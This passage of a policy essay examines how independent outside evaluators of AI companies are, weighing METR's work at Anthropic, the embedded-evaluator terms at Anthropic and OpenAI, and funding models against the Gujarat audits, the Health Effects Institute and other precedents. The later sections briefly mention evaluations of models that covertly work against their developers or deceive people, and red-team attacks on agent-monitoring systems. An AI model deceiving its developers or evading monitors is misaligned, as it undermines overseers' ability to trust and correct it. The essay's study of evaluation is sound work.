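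To decide whether an individual's conflict matters, METR asks its staff to write down the full details and how the person contributed. They then consider whether, if METR published all this, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would "have materially less trust in the assessment". This tests how a conflict would look as well as whether it affected anyone's judgement. AIS (2026), a report by a scholarly association for information systems, similarly separates actual conflicts from perceived ones. USAID (2024), a US government aid agency's disclosure form for outside evaluators, used a related test, covering facts that could lead "reasonable third parties" to doubt an evaluator's impartiality.

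The weakness of METR's test is that METR has to imagine how a reasonable outsider would react. People who work among AI researchers may see nothing unusual in a friendship or shared office that would trouble a stranger. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force it to withdraw.

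METR could test its guess about what outsiders would think with an experiment like Kesselheim's. It could give two groups of readers the same assessment, show only one group the full details of the staff's ties, and compare how much each group trusted the findings. This would not show whether that trust was justified, but it would be better evidence of outsiders' views than METR's guess.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

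From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its AI models. It estimated the rate at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

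METR disclosed a good deal about how it assessed AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. It took no payment and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

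Bak-Coleman, citing the disclosures in METR's own report, says one evaluator was also in talks with Anthropic about a job. So METR seems to have disclosed the talks, even though it could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. The talks could matter a lot in such a small team, depending on what the evaluator did. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest initial public offering ever, so the potential reward may also have been large.

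A medical journal would have asked each author to disclose consulting fees, shares and other relevant relationships from the past three years. It would also have asked them to list the free tokens as support and explain Anthropic's part in the design, analysis and publication. But the journals' standard form is hardly better than AEF-1 at covering the job talks, because it has no separate question about future employment, only a final line for other interests. Nature's journals do ask about "anticipated" employment. The safest course would have been to take the evaluator off the project when the talks began, as US federal law would generally require of an official.

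Even if an evaluator disclosed every tie, readers would struggle to correct its result for bias. It is unclear which answer a biased evaluator would prefer, because faster progress could please Anthropic's investors and alarm its regulators. The result also depends enough on the choice of method that an evaluator hoping for a job could hide some bias in that choice without making an error. METR estimated that its main measure rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

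Publishing the alternative estimates helps readers more than listing ties does, because it shows them how much the results depend on METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader case for this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for the public to rely on opaque expert judgement, so the evidence itself should be open.

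In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that a staff survey behind the verdict had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anyone who knows about surveys can weigh those objections without asking who funds METR. In November, readers had to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that Anthropic had removed, so they had more reason to care about conflicts of interest such as an evaluator's job talks.

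## Can the money be separated from the findings?

Readers would have less need to know about an evaluator's job negotiations or donors if the company being assessed had no say over who did the work or what they were paid. A firewall prevents research funders from controlling the choice of authors, the methods, the findings or publication. An experiment with pollution auditors in India provides the best measurement of what this separation can achieve.

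### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories in that system all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. For most plants, that was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

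*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a replacement on all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. For two years, about half of the plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The fee came from a central pool and was high enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges repeated one in five of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. Auditors in the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those in the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

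| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat readings to check the auditor | None | One in five |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors under the old system tended to report figures just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the repeat readings at those plants were over the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they were assigned and re-checked, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

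About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was small. So plants changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where they had reason to fear the consequences.

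### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. When they added the accuracy bonus a year later, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, provided that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants still under the old system, which is tentative evidence that the re-checks helped.

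Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weak alone. A factory could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. An auditor chosen by the factory would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Higher fees without checks would probably just have made auditors richer. The safest conclusion is that the whole package works and that the effect of any one part alone is unknown.

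The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people re-checking their work. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, although the regulator could close them for it. Costs were roughly $1,300 per plant, against estimated benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call these figures tentative.

The engineers in the experiment could also learn roughly what the right answer was by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet, a check that AI risk research often lacks. A second evaluator can rerun a test of whether an AI model gives useful help with a dangerous task, but nobody can measure whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

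### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their exhaust. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and each side produced research to defend its position. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute to produce research that both could trust. The EPA and the vehicle industry have typically each paid about half of the institute's budget.

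Both sponsors must agree on the institute's board members. The board appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies in open competition. A separate Review Committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary. The separation is useful because people who picked a study may want it to succeed.

The institute publishes every result along with the commentary. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must report every analysis they performed to the institute, which can see all the underlying data. This prevents sponsors from hiding unwelcome studies and researchers from quietly dropping unwelcome analyses.

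Sponsors do influence which subjects the institute studies. Every five years, the institute writes a research plan that responds to sponsors' needs, among others, and sponsors decide at the same time whether to renew their funding. Greenbaum was the institute's president when he gave this account, so he had reason to present the arrangement favourably. But he was open about the sponsors' role in setting priorities, whereas in 2000 the institute had claimed "complete autonomy" over those priorities.

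### The Six Cities re-analysis

The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of about 552,000 adults with the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles in the air. Industry and members of Congress attacked the research, and some demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

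Harvard and the cancer society asked the institute to organise an independent re-analysis and agreed to open their data to a team the institute would select. The board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Members of the Review Committee, with their own chair, then checked the group's work.

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), Krewski's team audited samples of the original records and found a few errors that made no material difference. Its estimates were very close to the originals, at 28% for the six cities and 18% for the larger study. The team then tried other methods and added factors such as income, climate and other pollutants. The link between particles and deaths remained, but it weakened when the team accounted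 for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the six cities, it also weakened substantially when the team accounted for the fall in particle levels over time.

Vehicle makers helped to pay for an organisation that confirmed evidence for stricter air pollution rules. The EPA also paid, and the main result suited it, but the institute also published the findings on sulphur dioxide, which complicated the agency's case against particles. Because the two sponsors wanted different answers, one of them was likely to raise a well-informed objection to any slant.

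The institute has since extended the model to oil and gas. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* page lists the EPA, a charitable foundation, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton. So far the results don't all favour one side. One study suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure, which a driller could cite against a stricter rule. Another identified oil and gas activity as the main source of air pollution around its study sites.

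An organisation with a firewall can still lose its funding. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA still paid more than industry overall, because its contracts for energy research more than doubled. But if the agency withdrew from the air pollution work, vehicle makers would pay for most of it. Even if the committees followed the same rules as before, the sponsors' interests would no longer be balanced.

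The institute also takes no position on policy. Its board worries that if it did, people would suspect later studies of supporting that position. The institute estimates risks and leaves others to decide how much pollution is acceptable. Its record is therefore evidence that a firewall can protect risk estimates, but not that one can protect judgments about acceptable risk.

### A second door at the tobacco companies' research centre

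In 1988 three American tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which also promised objective science and had outside scientists review proposals. Their reviews determined who received grants for "peer-reviewed" projects, but tobacco executives awarded grants for "special-reviewed" projects directly.

*Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) compared the two groups. The special projects were more likely to be about second-hand smoke, to support the industry's position, and to be used in the industry's arguments against smoking bans. The comparison is informative because both groups had the same sponsors and organisation. It can't show that executives changed anyone's results, since they may have picked researchers who already agreed with them. Either practice would have much the same effect on someone relying on the centre's output as a whole.

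The peer-reviewed projects may have helped the companies too. The study suggests that they gave the centre credibility and drew attention to other sources of indoor pollution. A company could therefore benefit from a real firewall around most of its grants if it kept control of the few that mattered most.

One of the centre's projects measured non-smokers' exposure to smoke in 16 American cities. It concluded that people breathed less smoke at work than at home, and tobacco companies cited this when arguing against workplace smoking bans. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) re-examined the data and found that exposure at work could be at least as high as at home. The centre closed in 1998. Two years later Philip Morris started a new grants programme whose review panel had almost the same structure, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*.

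### BP's money in the Gulf of Mexico

BP tried a firewall between itself and research that it alone funded. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the company promised $500 million over ten years for research on the spill's effects. A board of twenty scientists chose the projects. BP appointed half of the board, and an alliance of the five US Gulf states appointed the other half. Researchers could publish without BP's approval.

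BP committed the money for ten years in advance, so the board had less reason to worry about displeasing the company than an organisation that must seek renewal every few years. But BP could appoint half of the board, which was a weakness because the company faced enormous claims for the damage that the scientists were studying. These rules alone can't show whether the board's choices favoured BP. To find out, someone would have to compare the studies it funded with research on the same questions by scientists who had no BP money.

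### The Facebook election studies

Meta, Facebook's owner, went further than most sponsors to separate its money from the findings when it worked with outside academics to study its platforms during the 2020 US election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company, chose the questions and had the final say over the text. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor findings, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

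Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed people on both sides. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. He explained why to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

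The academics could not hold raw data on individual users. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They also depended on Meta to tell them which data existed. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

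Meta also limited the kinds of experiment the academics could run. They could test the effect of leaving Facebook or seeing posts in chronological order, but the company did not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could not study whether it could have built something better.

Meta also influenced the order of publication. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first. They expected those to show the smallest effects, and many of the resulting headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The choice also had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them, and the academics agreed to it. Still, the public heard the reassuring results first, although nobody suppressed the others.

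When the first four papers came out in July 2023, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that they added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* thought Clegg had overstated the findings. The academics had at least persuaded Meta not to publish the statement before the papers, and had their own press team to explain the results.

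### The settings changed during the experiment

A later dispute revealed a problem the agreement had not addressed. One of the four papers compared Facebook's usual algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the start of November, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to make untrustworthy election news less visible.

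*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, by Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues, showed that Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm reduced misinformation in the control group, the people who kept the usual feed. The changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin, and Meta reversed them in March 2021. Readers of the original paper could have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm limits misinformation, although the changed algorithm was in use for more than half of the experiment.

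The experiment may still have measured correctly how the two feeds differed in those weeks. Meta had a good reason to change the product, since false claims of election fraud were spreading, and there is no evidence that it did so to influence the study. But Meta controlled the product under study, and the paper did not account for Meta's changes.

AI evaluators face the same problem. A developer could change a model, its safeguards or its instructions after an evaluation but before release, perhaps for a good reason. An evaluator could reduce this risk by recording the exact version and settings tested, and by repeating some tests on the product customers receive.

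### Where the companies kept control

| Programme | Who paid | Who chose the researchers or auditors | What the companies still controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | A pool raised for the experiment | A random draw | Whether to file an audit at all |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers | A committee of scientists | Partly, the board's membership and the research priorities |
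| Center for Indoor Air Research | Three tobacco companies | Scientists or tobacco executives, depending on the project | The special projects |
| Gulf of Mexico research | BP | A board of scientists | Half of the board's appointments |
| Facebook election studies | Meta, though the academics took no money | Academics, from an existing research network | Raw data, some types of experiment, and the platform |

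The Facebook academics refused Meta's money, but this gave them only limited protection because they still had to ask the company to run their analyses. Scientists with grants from the Health Effects Institute could examine their own data and had to report all of their analyses, even though their funding came partly from vehicle makers. Like the Facebook academics, many AI evaluators refuse payment but depend on a developer for models and records, and some agreements let the company remove information from their reports.

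Pooling money from several companies isn't enough either. Three tobacco companies jointly funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, but all three wanted the same answer about second-hand smoke. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, had sponsors with opposing interests. In Gujarat, the factories did not pay the auditors, and someone else repeated the auditors' readings.

Only the Gujarat experiment compared a new system with the old one at randomly chosen plants. The other programmes differed in their subjects, sponsors and staff, so their rules may not explain all of the difference in results. But the tobacco centre and the Facebook project both had formal protections for researchers, and both sponsors kept control of something those protections didn't cover.

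### Two existing pools of AI money

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The companies and several philanthropic donors started the fund with more than $10 million for outside research on testing AI models and making them safer. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran it at first. A researcher with a grant from the fund depends less on any one company than one with a grant from OpenAI. But all the companies gain if the public thinks advanced AI is safe enough to sell. An outside administrator also protects researchers only as long as the sponsors keep it in place.

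AI companies' interests differ, though, because each can gain from a finding that a rival's model is dangerous. Research paid for by a shared fund is therefore probably more reliable when it compares companies' models than when it examines whether the whole industry is moving too fast.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. The money came from public bodies, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which also offered computing power. Like the Health Effects Institute, the project mixes government and industry money. However, the EPA was trying to regulate vehicle makers. The British government wants to attract AI companies as well as understand their risks, so its interests conflict less with theirs.

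The project pays for research on keeping AI systems under control and behaving as intended. This research is useful for reducing risk, but it doesn't directly address whether a particular company's risk is acceptable. A developer could support both of these funds generously and still be the only organisation to judge its own models.

### A levy on AI spending

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a larger fund to pay for outside assessments of companies' models. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so a company at the upper end would pay:

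$100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. Linking contributions to spending would let the budget for checking AI grow with the industry, without a new negotiation each time.

The plan's strongest part is that companies could not choose or pay their own assessors. The plan also includes rotation and accreditation, but these are less reassuring on their own, because Gujarat had both when 29% of readings were false. The fund would also need to repeat some of the assessors' tests.

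The fund would also need a way to make companies pay. Koivula and Tlaie ask the industry to set it up, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. A company that disliked an assessment could then stop contributing, or threaten to. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat, as would a ten-year commitment like BP's. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management and might benefit from such a fund. That is a reason for people other than assessors to write the fund's rules, though it doesn't weaken the argument.

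### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat system. It proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit private AI auditors, help pay for them through an industry fee, and assign them to audits. The proposal cites recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened the independence of federal agencies. It therefore relies on private auditors under government oversight instead of having an agency do all the testing.

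A clearinghouse would have fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat did. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked there each year, and they all measured the same pollutants. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model, and an expert on biological weapons can't easily replace an expert on models that evade human control. The clearinghouse could draw at random among the qualified auditors in each specialty, after excluding those with ties to the developer or its competitors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these longer assignments would suit AI companies.

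Repeat tests could deter auditors even if the clearinghouse repeated only a minority. Suppose an auditor misreports five results, and the clearinghouse repeats each result with a probability of one in five. The chance that it repeats at least one of the false results is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The second auditor would need access to the same version of the model and the original test records. Some results would differ even if the first audit was sound, because AI models can give different answers to the same question. The clearinghouse would therefore have to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure.

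Political pressure is a risk too. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might favour lenient auditors. Choosing auditors by public random draw would make that harder, but the government could still influence which auditors receive accreditation, so outsiders would need to see the criteria and the reasons for each refusal.

The weakest point is that the industry fee would be opt-in. If the audits are voluntary too, the companies with the most to hide can stay out, and a good average result among the participants would be weak evidence about the rest. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, nearly a third of the plants did not submit one.

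## How independent are the outside evaluators who work inside AI companies?

AI companies still choose most of their outside evaluators, as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators learn far more this way, but the company decides whom to admit, what they see and how much they may publish.

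Before this, evaluators mostly saw what the company gave them. When METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The academics who studied Facebook had a similar problem, because they could not ask for data they didn't know existed. An embedded evaluator can look for evidence that the company hasn't offered.

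Better access can also reveal differences between a company's private and public statements. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research by less than double. METR read the private version, which was less certain. As Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small and the public wording was defensible, but nobody could have found the difference from the public version alone. In Exxon's case, outsiders needed decades to make the same kind of comparison.

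### The terms

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and the use of its internal tools. They have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

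Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. The first it announced was Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic pays Accenture, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture therefore has a financial reason to keep Anthropic as a client, and its other business benefits if companies trust AI enough to buy it.

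OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models work covertly against the company's intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce will review the company's own tests for deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

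The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire had turned down an OpenAI offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. The work may be valuable, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who are themselves being evaluated.

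The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Other evaluators at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though Anthropic gives free use of its models | Anthropic, in Accenture's case | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
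| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Less than METR's | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | METR decides | Anthropic signs off reports by firms new to the work | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff conversations | Transluce decides, but can publish no results on internal-only models |
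| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require removal of certain sensitive findings | Part of the sign-off | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information and to delay | OpenAI can ask to remove any non-public information and to delay |
| Termination | No fixed end, but Anthropic can withdraw access | Investment planned over five years | After four months | After six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for 2027 |

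### Negotiations over publication

In September, both companies promised their evaluators the freedom to work as they saw fit. On 13 October, Reuters reported that the companies had been seeking substantial control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on two people who knew about the talks. Until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced the terms for METR.

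The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two AI companies at once. The fear is reasonable, since METR now works inside both companies and each would benefit greatly from knowing what the other is doing. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said it usually only removes secret details.

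A company with the right to remove secrets from an outside assessment can remove much of its content. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of its research, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would help everyone do it. But in an assessment of AI research, the same reason could justify removing almost any of the useful evidence.

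Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four companies. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, so they can't establish a trend. But an evaluator with deeper access will probably see more commercial secrets, so it may be better informed but less able to show readers the evidence for its conclusions.

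Under OpenAI's more specific terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours and from employees who misremember. But if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other proof. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

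Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Suppose it tested four released models and one internal model, and found that only the internal one deceived people. The public would see just the four reassuring results. As with the antidepressant trials, the published results would be correct but give a false impression overall. One safeguard is that Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.

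OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is one of seven principles it set out for outside assessors in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers routinely give software companies such time so that criminals don't learn of a weakness before the company repairs it. The argument for delay is weaker when evaluators find that a model is too risky to release, because the company could release the model during the delay and the public would learn of the finding too late to object.

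### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September set five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that keep full editorial control. METR's work at Anthropic largely meets these conditions. An evaluator whose reports Anthropic must approve does not meet them, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers fits them poorly.

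Both companies have engaged multiple organisations with different expertise. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators say where they disagree with each other and with employees.

The openness condition requires companies to let evaluators publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's right to remove "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is broader than that, and the ban on results about internal models clearly conflicts with the condition. The condition also calls for direct contact with the board, and OpenAI does better there because Transluce can take complaints straight to the Safety and Security Committee.

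Evaluators should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding in retaliation for unflattering conclusions. METR and Transluce don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, so they could keep operating after a dispute with one. But they would lose their access to that company, and other funding could not replace it.

Evaluators should see what the company's senior risk assessors see, and be able to talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. METR's access at Anthropic comes close. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators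 seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will deter the employees who have something awkward to report.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic made the same point about standards when it announced the partnership with Accenture.

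Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms that fall short of the letter in at least two ways. This is a sign of weak bargaining power more than bad faith, because Transluce probably had to accept a restricted pilot or have none. Transluce published the terms and will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

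Apollo relies on the same principle, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Readers therefore know not to take a mild final report as reassurance. But those questions would remain unanswered, and OpenAI may prefer a little criticism of its access rules to an unwelcome finding.

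### Dependence on the host

Critics mainly worry that the company can end the arrangement. SE Gyges argued in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know they can "simply be kicked out" if they cause trouble. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

In May METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave METR much more access. A company may therefore put up with criticism, or even find it useful as proof that its evaluator is independent. But METR had agreed with the report's conclusion and criticised only the evidence for it. Nobody knows how a company would treat an evaluator that called the company's risk unacceptable.

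SE Gyges also thinks METR is far too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. Lack of money is probably not the reason, since METR says in its *Updates* that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its website lists 27 technical staff, more than SE Gyges's description suggests, but they also evaluate OpenAI and do their own research.

Small teams can still find important problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A two-person team, with one member from METR, did the same at OpenAI. Small teams are less able to show that nothing is wrong, because six people can't check everything in a company of thousands.

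SE Gyges also objects that the free tokens METR accepts, the units of text that AI companies charge for, are worth a lot of money. The objection is weak where METR uses the tokens to test the company's own models, since that is just part of having access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR also uses them for research and engineering. The objection is stronger there, because METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens or do less of this work.

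The social ties that METR has disclosed also extend to its funders. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre that METR grew out of, as well as a RAND Corporation programme that more recently gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant that money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

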